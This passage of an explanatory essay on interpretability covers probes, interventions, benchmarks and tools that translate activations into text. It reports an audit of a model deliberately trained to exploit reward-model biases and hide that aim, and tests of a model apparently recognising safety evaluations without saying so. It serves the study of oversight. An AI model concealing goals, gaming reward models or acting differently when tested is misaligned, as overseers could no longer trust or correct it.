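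*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B activates on questions about two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

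These results depend on which models and texts researchers examine. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need for each token if the loss may rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Anyone following a larger model's computation would therefore have to examine far more neurons, even if each one were clear.

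The post also questions the choice of model. The Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues tested is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons. In two other models of this type, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the router sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai had not yet checked whether this was also true of the Qwen model. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate problematic behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Neurons that look simple on ordinary text may behave in more complex ways in those situations.

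A model with understandable neurons could still have superposition elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons that read from and write to the stream. Probes and sparse autoencoders often work on the residual stream, so they could be necessary even if Cammarata is right about neurons.

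Even a neuron that represents only one feature may be one of many that represent it. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of these represent concepts related to the fact. A monitor that reads only a few neurons may therefore miss part of a feature. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that selected neurons detect harmful text better than keyword searches do, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

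## Where the three answers disagree

A monitor can read a feature reliably from a model's activations even if the model never uses that feature. Does the model then represent it? In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property, which Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, restates:

- *Information*: the activations carry information about the property.
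- *Use*: the system uses that information to perform a particular task.
- *Misrepresentation*: the activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

In the XOR network, h3 carries information about c but fails the use criterion. The reading along (1, −2, 0) meets all three criteria for a XOR b. It equals a XOR b, the output depends on it, and patching h2 could make it wrong, which would make the output wrong too.

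The information criterion excludes very little, because almost every prompt produces a unique activation in a language model. Showing that the model uses the information is much harder, and most of the experiments below are about that.

Yetman rejects Harding's third criterion, misrepresentation. Harding argues that representing something correctly should explain success and misrepresenting it should explain failure. But someone who always holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, and a map that is right only about the highways will serve a driver who never leaves them. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which sets out conditions for attributing beliefs to language models, also calls the criterion redundant for its purposes. Misrepresentation is still useful in experiments, because when an activation encodes a property incorrectly, a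 researcher can see whether the output matches the encoded value or the true one.

Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to a single task, whereas a city map helps explain trips between any two places in the city. The objection is fair for representation in general, but an experiment can only test the tasks it includes, and a feature that has no effect on one task may matter for another.

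### Readable but unused

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes how a probe could mislead researchers about the Othello network. If the network had stored only the list of moves, a probe that learned the rules of Othello during its own training could still have computed the board from that list. Interventions on the encoded board made this explanation unlikely, but similar tests have given weaker evidence for other features.

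Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using data in which a chosen feature could not help. For tense, they kept only the 69,652 sentence pairs, from a standard set of 392,702, in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They then trained probes to tell past from present tense in other sentences. For one type of network, the probe was right 82.8 per cent of the time, compared with 82.9 per cent when the network had been trained on the same number of ordinary pairs and 50 per cent for guessing. The results were similar for whether the subject or object was singular.

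Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which earlier researchers had trained on a different task. In networks that started with random vectors, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent. The control was imperfect because the software that sorted sentences by tense agreed with the benchmark's labels only 89 per cent of the time. Some present-tense sentences probably remained, but it is hard to see how they could explain nearly identical scores.

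In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a feature by deleting it from the model's activations. They trained a linear probe to predict the feature, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT's final step could still predict words. Accuracy before the deletion was 94 per cent because the words were visible in the input. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

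| Deleted feature | Probe accuracy before deletion (%) | Directions deleted | Word prediction after deletion (%) | After deleting random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
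| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could read phrase boundaries well, but deleting that information did not harm word prediction. Deleting detailed parts of speech ruined word prediction and did far more damage than random deletion. When the researchers gave the labels back to the model and retrained its final step, accuracy returned to 92.7 per cent, so most of the damage came from losing that feature. The evidence for grammatical relations is weaker, because deleting them removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and random deletion was nearly as harmful.

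Elazar and colleagues made these deletions just before the final step. They suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, which this experiment could not rule out.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model factual statements, told it to answer incorrectly, and recorded whether it said "True" or "False". The probe scored 0.98 at separating true statements from false ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They then ranked the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe's, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

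Ablating features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13 per cent of answers with 16 features and 27 per cent with 54. Ablating features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6 per cent, and ablating random features flipped 1 per cent. The gap between the shared and probe-only features was smaller in further checks. Over five repetitions, the shared features flipped 10.5 per cent and the probe-only features 5.9 per cent. On statements not used for the rankings, the figures were 12.2 and 8.5 per cent.

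Removing the probe's entire direction flipped 18 per cent of answers, so the direction did matter. Ranking features by alignment failed because it ignores how active each feature is. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activation of 0.1 adds only 0.09 to the probe's reading, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activation of 5 adds 1.5. When the researchers selected 16 features using both alignment and activation, ablating them flipped 17.6 per cent of answers, compared with 6.1 per cent for the 16 best-aligned features.

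The flips did not make the model more honest. Of 90 changed answers in one test, 86 went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent. The study also covers only one model, one layer, one autoencoder and essentially one task.

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tracked both readability and influence through training in six sizes of Pythia, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. At eight points between training steps 1,000 and 143,000, Xun trained probes to read the variable that determined the right answer in several simple tasks. Xun then added each probe's direction to the activations and measured how the right answer's lead over its closest rival changed.

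On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, the probes scored at least 0.99 from step 1,000 onward, while the largest model's own answers started at 0.52, barely better than guessing, and rose above 0.9 only at the last checkpoint. The probes' early scores may partly reflect the wording of the prompts, since even random layers preserve much of their input. Steering had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training step, where its result was within two standard deviations of what random directions produced. In four of the other five, steering towards the right answer made that answer less likely.

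With 48 comparisons, about two would fall outside that range by chance, so the five exceptions are not strong evidence. The lack of a clear effect in the larger models is also limited evidence, because measurement noise in the two largest was about 0.03 logits, roughly twice the biggest effect Xun measured anywhere. Xun repeated the experiment on two sizes of another model, OLMo-2, and the results pointed the same way, but Xun rated this replication as weak under rules fixed in advance.

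### Wrong answers from activations that contain the right one

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave small language models prompts that assign a word to each of two keys, for example "apple" to the first and "banana" to the second. Filler text follows each assignment, and a question at the end asks for one of the words. When Qwen2.5-3B chose the wrong word after 256 tokens of filler, a linear probe on its last layer still found the right word 74 per cent of the time, against about 2 per cent by chance. With 1,024 tokens of filler, restating the assignment near the question raised the number of correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400.

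Karim and colleagues measure the gap with a ratio,

I(V; Y) / I(V; H),

where V is the right word, H is the model's activation and Y is the word it chooses. A low ratio means that the activation contains the answer but the output does not reflect it. In practice, the ratio is close to a restatement of the model's accuracy, because I(V; H) is almost always as large as it can be. The probe's success is more informative, because it shows that the right word was also easy to read.

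I(V; Y), which the researchers call "used information", does not measure which features drive an output. In the XOR network, the feature a drives the output but has no mutual information with it.

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, found a similar gap when they tested eight models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 80 questions about worlds that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. Probes trained only on questions that agreed with common sense recovered the answer supported by the prompt at least about 97 per cent of the time. The models' own yes-or-no answers were right only 35 to 53 per cent of the time. A wrong answer on such a test therefore does not show that the model failed to work out the right one, nor does the probe's success show that the model could have used that answer.

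### Used equally but represented unequally

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that computes two features of its input, an easy one that is linear in the input and a hard one that is highly non-linear. The network got both right on all the new examples, and it computed both from its last hidden layer the same way, with a weighted sum and a cut-off. But the easy feature accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance in that layer's activations, and the hard one for only about 5 per cent.

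For example, suppose a layer has two units. The first is 3 or −3, depending on the easy feature, and the second is 1 or −1, depending on the hard one. The sign of each unit gives its feature exactly. If each value is equally likely, the variances are 9 and 1, so the easy feature accounts for 90 per cent of the total variance.

Many common methods, such as *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, treat variance as a sign of importance. In the two-unit layer, the first such direction is the easy feature. In Lampinen and colleagues' network, the first several directions separated the inputs clearly by the easy feature but hardly at all by the hard one, so a researcher who examined only those directions would miss half of what the network does.

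*Representational similarity analysis* compares two networks by measuring how far apart each one places every pair of inputs, then correlating the two sets of distances. The table gives squared distances for the two-unit layer and for two networks that each have only one of its units.

| Inputs that differ in | Both features | Easy feature only | Hard feature only |
|---|---|---|---|
| the hard feature | 4 | 0 | 4 |
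| the easy feature | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| both features | 40 | 36 | 4 |

The distances in the first network correlate at 0.99 with those in the easy-only network and at −0.41 with those in the hard-only one. If both units had values of 1 and −1, both correlations would be 0.5. Lampinen and colleagues saw the same kind of distortion in trained networks. A network that computed both features looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one. Networks trained only on the hard feature did not look particularly similar even to one another.

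Part of the explanation is that training tends to learn simple features first, and the features learned first take up more of the variance. Training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Another part is that there are more ways to represent a non-linear feature. Besides the original XOR network, for example, there is one that computes

ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a).

The second network's hidden layer keeps a = 1, b = 0 apart from a = 0, b = 1, which the original merges, but it merges a = b = 0 with a = b = 1, which the original keeps apart. Neither hidden layer can therefore be worked out from the other, yet the two networks always give the same output.

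Lampinen and colleagues cite a mathematical analysis by Braun, Grant and Saxe, who showed that similarity of function and similarity of representation can also diverge in deep networks without non-linear functions. The simplest case has a hidden layer h = W₁x and an output W₂h. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W₁ with MW₁ and W₂ with W₂M⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged but turns h into Mh. This can stretch some features and shrink others, so the variance of a feature in h need not reflect how much the output depends on it.

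How strongly a layer represents a feature can make a real difference. In the two-unit layer, it takes a change of more than 3 to push the easy feature across its cut-off but only a little over 1 for the hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues accept that variance can have effects of this kind, but they worry about the conclusions researchers draw from it. Interventions do not fully solve the problem, because researchers often use the same variance-based methods to decide where to intervene. They may then confirm that the easy feature matters and never look for the hard one.

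### Used but unreadable

*Homomorphic encryption* separates use from readability as far as possible. It allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A simple scheme for XOR shows how this can work. To encrypt the bits a and b, someone picks two random key bits, k and m, and computes

e₁ = a XOR k, e₂ = b XOR m.

The computer receives only e₁ and e₂, and returns e₁ XOR e₂. Someone who knows the keys then XORs the result with k and m, which cancels the keys and leaves a XOR b. For example, if a = 1, b = 0 and both keys are 1, the computer receives 0 and 1 and returns 1. Because the two keys cancel each other, the decrypted answer is also 1, which equals a XOR b.

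Without the keys, nobody can learn anything about a from e₁, because e₁ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever a is. A probe on the computer's internal state would predict a no better than chance, even though changing a always changes the final answer. This scheme handles only XOR, while full homomorphic encryption can run any algebraic circuit on encrypted data.

Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption to show that a system can compute with features without representing them in a readable form. They do not suggest that trained networks encrypt anything. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical purposes, and they think similar limits on efficiency may push networks towards simpler and more readable formats. Still, their example shows that we cannot conclude that a network does not use a feature just because a probe fails to find it.

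### When an intervention has no effect

A failed intervention is also limited evidence that a feature doesn't affect the output. Suppose that a layer stores a feature z twice, as (z, z), and that the output depends only on the second copy. A probe might learn to read z from the first copy and be right every time. Changing or deleting that copy would not change the output, even though z drives it.

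In general, if the output reads a layer along direction u, adding λ times a probe's direction w changes that reading by

λ(u · w),

where u · w is the sum of the products of their matching entries. In the example, w = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1), so the product is zero, however large λ is. This is one possible explanation of Xun's results. They suggest that the models' answers barely depend on the probe's direction, but the models may still use the same variable in another form. Xun also limits the conclusion to whether a direction that is good for reading is good for steering.

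Amnesic probing handles duplicates better because it probes and deletes repeatedly. After it deletes the first copy of z, the next probe finds the second, and deleting that one changes the output. However, it may have to delete hundreds of directions, which can damage other features. It also removes only what a linear probe can find, and backup components elsewhere in the network can still compensate for the loss.

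A researcher can find a direction that the model uses and still miss its effect by choosing the wrong edit. Ding and Zhang found a direction in Qwen2.5-7B that separates questions with opposite answers. Pushing activations along it changed accuracy on questions that contradict common sense by at most 2.5 percentage points. Deleting it while the model processed 30 pairs of ordinary questions removed 96 per cent of the difference between the model's output probabilities for the two questions in a pair, whereas deleting a random direction removed almost none. The comparison is not exact, because the two tests used different questions and measured different things. Still, a researcher who had only pushed along the direction might have concluded that the model does not use it.

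Ding and Zhang also replaced the model's whole activation with its activation on a matching common-sense question, which corrected 57 per cent of 42 wrong answers. This is weaker evidence about the direction, because they did this at the end of a 28-layer network, where replacing the whole activation is close to replacing the answer.

The effects of different features can also cancel out. Tiwari and colleagues found that ablating 96 shared features flipped 31 per cent of answers, but ablating all 126 flipped only 10 per cent, because the last 30 pushed the answer in the opposite direction. If they had tested only the full set, the features would have seemed much less important than they are.

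A feature may also be spread so widely that no small edit makes much difference. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) examines a network with only 27 million parameters that solves Sudoku by repeatedly revising its internal state. Linear probes detected whether a cell broke one of the rules with about 88 per cent accuracy. Deleting the probes' directions did no more harm than deleting random ones, while deleting the network's entire main internal state lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points. Features from a sparse autoencoder did not pinpoint the mechanism either. Removing the 50 most active features lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, and removing 50 at random lowered it by 3.4.

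Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the computation is distributed across the network's state, but they acknowledge that choosing features by activation strength may have caused them to miss a compact mechanism. In either case, it would be a mistake to conclude that the network ignores the rules of Sudoku.

A single edit that leaves the output unchanged is not enough to show that a model does not use a feature. The argument is stronger if the same kind of edit works on a feature the model is known to use, and if the researcher tries several layers and several ways of removing the feature. It is strongest when the design itself establishes that the feature is unused, as the zero weight on h3 does and Ravichander and colleagues' training data largely does.

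### What each result supports

Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, recommends writing down, before an experiment, the strongest conclusion each comparison could support. Sion tested whether a language model choosing between routes also represents a route it does not take. An exploratory version of the experiment was flawed because a probe that could identify the chosen route could also identify the other by elimination. In a corrected version, the probe was right 52.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Controls showed that the method could detect other signals, but Sion did not conclude that the model lacked a representation of the route not taken.

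The following table applies this approach to retention, encoding and driving features.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe reads the feature and passes its controls | The layer retains the feature in a form this kind of reader can use | Whether the model uses it |
| A probe fails | This reader could not extract the feature from these data | Whether the feature is present in another form, and whether the model uses it |
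| Pushing along or deleting one direction has no effect | This edit does not affect this output | Whether the model uses another copy, another direction or a backup |
| Deleting everything a linear probe can read has no effect | Later layers do not need the feature in linear form for this task | Whether earlier layers or other tasks need it |
| The same deletion does much more harm than random deletion | Later layers depend on the feature or on something deleted with it | Which of the two it is, unless restoring the feature repairs the damage |
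| Exchanging the activation along a direction changes new outputs as predicted | The direction can control the output in the way the hypothesis says | Whether the model normally works this way, and whether other directions do the same job |
| A feature accounts for much of the variance | The layer represents it strongly | How much the output depends on it |
| Two networks have similar representations | They share some strongly represented features | Whether they compute the same things |
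| Two networks give the same outputs | They compute the same function on the inputs tested | Whether they represent or compute it in the same way |

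## Testing claims against known answers, and tools that turn activations into text

A convincing but false interpretation of a large model can go unnoticed because nobody can check it by hand, as they can with the XOR network. Randomising a network's weights, or retraining it on images without the pixels that an attribution method scores highest, can expose some bad methods, but neither test supplies the right answer. Researchers have therefore built test cases in which they know at least part of the answer in advance.

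Researchers need different known answers to test different kinds of claims. To test claims about what a model retains, they need something that an activation certainly contains and something that it cannot contain. Both are easy to find in language models. Researchers have the prompt and can check any information about it that a tool supposedly recovers from the activation. In a decoder-only transformer, an activation cannot depend on later tokens, so a tool that correctly names a later word must have predicted it or picked up the model's own prediction. To test claims about which features drive outputs, researchers need a network whose working parts they chose, and to test claims about encoding, they need to have put a feature in a known place.

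### Networks with a known mechanism

In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. A program that counts how often each token occurs, for example, becomes a network that does the same thing. The compiler gives each of the program's variables its own coordinates in the residual stream, so a researcher knows where the network encodes each variable and which components compute it. A circuit search should find exactly those components, and a probe should find those coordinates.

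Unlike trained networks, compiled networks have mostly zero weights and variables that do not overlap, so a method could succeed on them and still fail on a network with superposition. In 2024 Rohan Gupta and colleagues tried to get closer to real networks with InterpBench, a set of small transformers that they trained to follow known programs. Training penalised a network if swapping a chosen component's activation between two inputs did not change the output as the program predicted, or if a component outside the program's circuit had any effect. The weights come from training, but the researchers still know which components should affect the output.

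### Scoring methods on ordinary language models

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared interpretability methods on four existing language models and on one that they trained to contain a known circuit. MIB stands for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The existing models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B, and there are four tasks:

- completing sentences like the one about John, Mary and the drink
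- adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits
- answering multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, which the prompt states
- answering multiple-choice science questions from school exams.

A model's mechanism for a task is worth looking for only if the model does the task well. GPT-2 Small correctly completes 92 per cent of the sentences but correctly answers only 6 per cent of the colour questions.

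One track of the benchmark scores methods that find which components drive an output. A method ranks the connections in a model, and the benchmark keeps the top 0.1 per cent, then the top 0.2 per cent, and so on up to all of them. Each time, it patches everything outside the circuit with activations from a second prompt, the counterfactual. The benchmark measures faithfulness with the same ratio as in activation patching,

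f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference for the circuit C, for the whole model N, and for the model with everything patched, ∅. The benchmark then computes two scores. The *circuit performance ratio* is essentially the average of f over all circuit sizes, and higher is better. The *circuit-model distance* is the average gap between f and 1, and 0 is best.

Both scores can be computed without knowing the true circuit, and the XOR network shows what can go wrong as a result. In this example, the clean input is (1, 0, 1), the counterfactual input is (1, 1, 0), and m is the output. The table shows scores for three possible rankings of the hidden units. Each score is a simple average over circuits of one, two and three units.

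| Ranking | f with one, two and three units | Performance ratio | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| h2, h1, h3 | 2, 1, 1 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| h1, h2, h3 | −1, 1, 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| h3, h2, h1 | 0, 2, 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The last ranking puts the unused unit h3 first, yet it has the same distance as the ranking above it and a much better performance ratio. This ranking benefits from the unnatural output of 2 that h2 produces without h1. Anyone who knows the circuit can see that the first two rankings are right and the last is wrong.

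Mueller and colleagues could make this kind of check only on the model with the known circuit. They measured how often a method ranks a connection inside that circuit above one outside it, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists these scores alongside the results of an open competition on the benchmark, in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. Most of the methods in the table below estimate the effect of every connection from gradients.

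| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | Distance, name task, GPT-2 | Distance, colour questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Gradients, average activations as replacements | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Gradients, counterfactual activations as replacements | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| The same, with integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| The same, with integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
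| Competition entry that drops unstable connections | not tested | 0.02 | 0.45 |

On GPT-2, using average activations gives a distance about ten times as large as using counterfactual ones. On the known circuit, however, averaging beats two of the three counterfactual methods. One possible reason is that the distance score uses counterfactual activations, which favours methods that also use them. The two columns also come from different models, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, a low distance does not guarantee that a method has found the right connections.

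The competition entry in the last row discards connections whose estimated effect changes sign across samples of the training data. It had some of the lowest distances but did badly on Llama's colour questions. Another team combined several methods and reached a performance ratio of 2.43 on GPT-2's name task. This means its circuits favoured the right name far more strongly than the whole model does, presumably because they left out components that work against it. Such circuits are useful for finding the components that help the model, but they do not describe how the whole model behaves.

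### Finding where a model holds a variable

The benchmark's other track is about encoding. The researcher names a variable in a simple algorithm for the task. For an addition task, the variable might be whether the last digits add up to more than 9, so that a 1 has to be carried. A method then picks a place in the model and a way of rewriting the activation there as a list of features. The benchmark exchanges the chosen features between two prompts and checks whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. Another set of prompts tests whether a method can isolate one attribute of a city, such as its country, from others, such as its continent and language.

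Distributed alignment search did best on this track, which is partly to be expected because it trains directly on the kind of exchange that the benchmark scores. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain "neurons". This result is more informative because both methods divide up an activation without using information about the task, which makes the comparison fairer. "Neuron" here means a single coordinate of any activation, including the residual stream, so the result does not show that the units Cammarata studied are easy to interpret.

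One team entered this track of the competition and improved on earlier scores, using low-dimensional features and non-linear maps. Sutter and colleagues' theorem is a reason for caution about non-linear maps, but the benchmark has some protection because its private test set for the name task uses names and objects absent from the training set. Sutter and colleagues' own map failed under this kind of change.

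In both benchmark tracks, the researcher knows which output the hypothesis predicts, but does not need to know where an ordinary model encodes a variable, or even whether the model uses it. A high score therefore has the same limits as any other successful exchange of activations.

Benchmark results for sparse autoencoders have also been discouraging. In 2025 Adam Karvonen and colleagues released SAEBench, which scores autoencoders on eight measures. They found that autoencoders that scored better on the usual measures, such as reconstruction error for a given sparsity, did not reliably do better on practical tasks. The same year, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues found in AxBench that simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders at detecting concepts and steering a model's output.

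### Models with a planted trait

Safety auditors often want to know something about the whole model, such as whether it has a hidden goal. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to have one and asked four teams of researchers to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not.

The model's hidden aim was to exploit errors in reward models, the networks that score answers in much chatbot training. It was first trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as favoring recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them and to conceal why. To win, an auditor has to discover that the model knows it is exploiting the known biases of reward models, not just notice a symptom such as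 the chocolate.

Later in 2025 Trenton Bricken and colleagues gave the task to an AI agent. It found the root cause in 13 per cent of runs, and combining the findings of many parallel runs raised this to 42 per cent. But sparse autoencoders helped the team's agents only if researchers had trained the autoencoders on the same documents as the model. A company auditing its own model may not know which documents matter, and there may be no single set that does.

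In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) repeated the audit with a tool that translates activations into text. They trained both this tool and a new sparse autoencoder only on generic data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents without access to the model's training data won 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the new tool and less than 3 per cent of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. Its features identified individual quirks, such as the chocolate, but not the idea that connected them. These rates cannot be compared with those from 2025 because the auditing agent and its other tools had changed.

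The new tool was not always useful. It did not significantly increase the number of quirks that agents found. Agents that could search the invented documents did well with search alone, and the tool almost distracted them from searching.

An audit of this kind tests whether a tool leads people to a true hypothesis about a model. A successful auditor shows that information about the hidden aim can be read, but does not have to find where the model encodes it or which components use it. Most of the evidence that the aim affects behaviour comes from the people who planted it.

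### How a text tool works

A probe answers one question, whereas a text tool can describe anything it detects in an activation. The earliest of these tools were trained on questions with known answers. In *LatentQA*, researchers collect activations, pair them with questions and approximate answers, and train a language model to answer from the activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) extends this method. The researcher writes a prompt with placeholder tokens, inserts another model's activations at those positions, and asks a question in ordinary language. The training tasks include answering yes-or-no questions, answering questions about hidden instructions, and recovering the text just before or after an activation.

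These methods need examples for which researchers already know what an activation contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoder avoids this requirement by using two modified copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives one activation in place of a word and writes four or five short descriptions of it. The *reconstructor* receives only these descriptions and tries to reproduce the activation. The method has three steps:

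1. Collect activations from many texts and have another model summarise each text up to that point. Train the verbaliser to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.
2. For each new activation, sample several descriptions from the verbaliser and measure how far each reconstruction is from the original.
3. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the error, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbaliser favour descriptions that gave a smaller error. A penalty keeps its writing close to the style it learned in the first step.

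The researchers report the fraction of variance explained,

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation).

It was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the first step and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had started the second, the verbaliser's text described a playful verse that would probably end with "rabbit". It also quoted a line about a white jacket, but the prompt contained no such line.

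### Does the text report the activation?

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly, so a good reconstruction does not show that the description is true. In an extreme case, a verbaliser could name each of the six possible activations of the XOR network's hidden layer after a different fruit, and the reconstructor could recover them all perfectly. A verbaliser that wrote "c is 1" whenever c was 0, and vice versa, would do equally well despite being wrong every time.

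Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training objective does not require the text to mean anything. They tested for private codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling them and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so a code like the fruit names is unlikely. The tests would not detect the verbaliser that swaps 0 and 1, because translation preserves false statements as well as true ones. The main safeguard against such swaps is the first training step, in which the verbaliser learns from summaries of real text.

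The researchers could directly check claims about the input, and many were false. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a source that the text did not mention. Claims were right more often when they concerned general themes rather than details, and when they recurred across neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for judging individual claims. None of these checks covers claims about what the model is thinking, the claims auditors most want.

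The verbaliser may also report its own inference rather than something the model encoded. Suppose a user mentions night shifts on a hospital ward, and the tool reports that the model takes the user for a nurse. The model may have encoded "nurse", or the activation may have revealed only the hospital ward, and the verbaliser guessed the rest. An activation nearly always identifies its whole prompt, so a powerful tool has a lot of information from which to guess. Simpler tools are less able to make such inferences. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe one that reads out concepts with a single linear map at each layer.

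One control is to give an ordinary language model the prompt, without the activation, and ask it the same questions as the tool. If that model does as well, the tool's accuracy isn't evidence that the tool reports anything beyond the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that a model with the full input would probably score highly on all five of their main accuracy tests. They use those tests only to compare versions of their tool.

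A harder test uses information that is not in the input. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) distinguishes between what a reader could learn from an activation and what it could learn from the input alone. It points out that a monitor with access to activations can outperform a transcript-reading monitor only if the activations reveal more than the input does. Secrets that researchers train into a model are one example of such information, and activation oracles have recovered some of them.

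The planted-trait audit partly meets this standard, because a request for an omelette recipe contains no information about reward models. However, the verbaliser began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its mention of the Oxford study could have come from traces of the invented documents in its weights rather than from the activations. Tools trained on a later layer did not mention reward models, which is evidence that those traces were not enough by themselves. A further control would be to give the same verbaliser activations from a model that was not trained on the documents.

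Another way to separate the activation's effect from the input's is to change the activation and keep the prompt fixed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this method to study whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognises safety tests without saying so. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if the text generated from any of those tokens' activations referred to a test. Pushing activations towards awareness increased the number of responses counted as aware on all six evaluations they tried, and pushing the other way reduced it. A method that used only the prompt could not have detected these changes.

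On ordinary transcripts, the tool found signs of awareness on 26 per cent of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with under 1 per cent of real conversations that users shared for training. The absolute figures are hard to interpret because a response counts as aware if the grader flags the description of any one of 50 tokens. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, these errors alone would make about 5 per cent of responses count as aware (1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). The researchers therefore recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

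Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but deny that the experiments show this state is a belief about being tested. A state that tracks artificial wording or benchmark format would differ in the same way.

Editing the text comes closer to showing what drives an output. For the couplet, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and reconstructed activations from both versions. They added the difference between the two to the model's activation. The model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and about half the time it produced the new rhyme. This might only mean that the edit made the word "mouse" more likely. In a better test, the user asked for an odd number, but the prompt included information that even numbers earned a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model give odd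 numbers more often, even though the edit mentioned no particular number. The effect depended on small details of the setup, and the researchers could not reproduce the model's original behaviour through Anthropic's public service.

A text tool's failure to mention a concept is weaker evidence than a positive report. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether an activation contains a concept from whether an oracle can put it into words. Different tools can also describe the same activation differently. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* compared an oracle's answers with an autoencoder's descriptions and found that they shared only a minority of their concepts.

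### Anthropic's change of priorities

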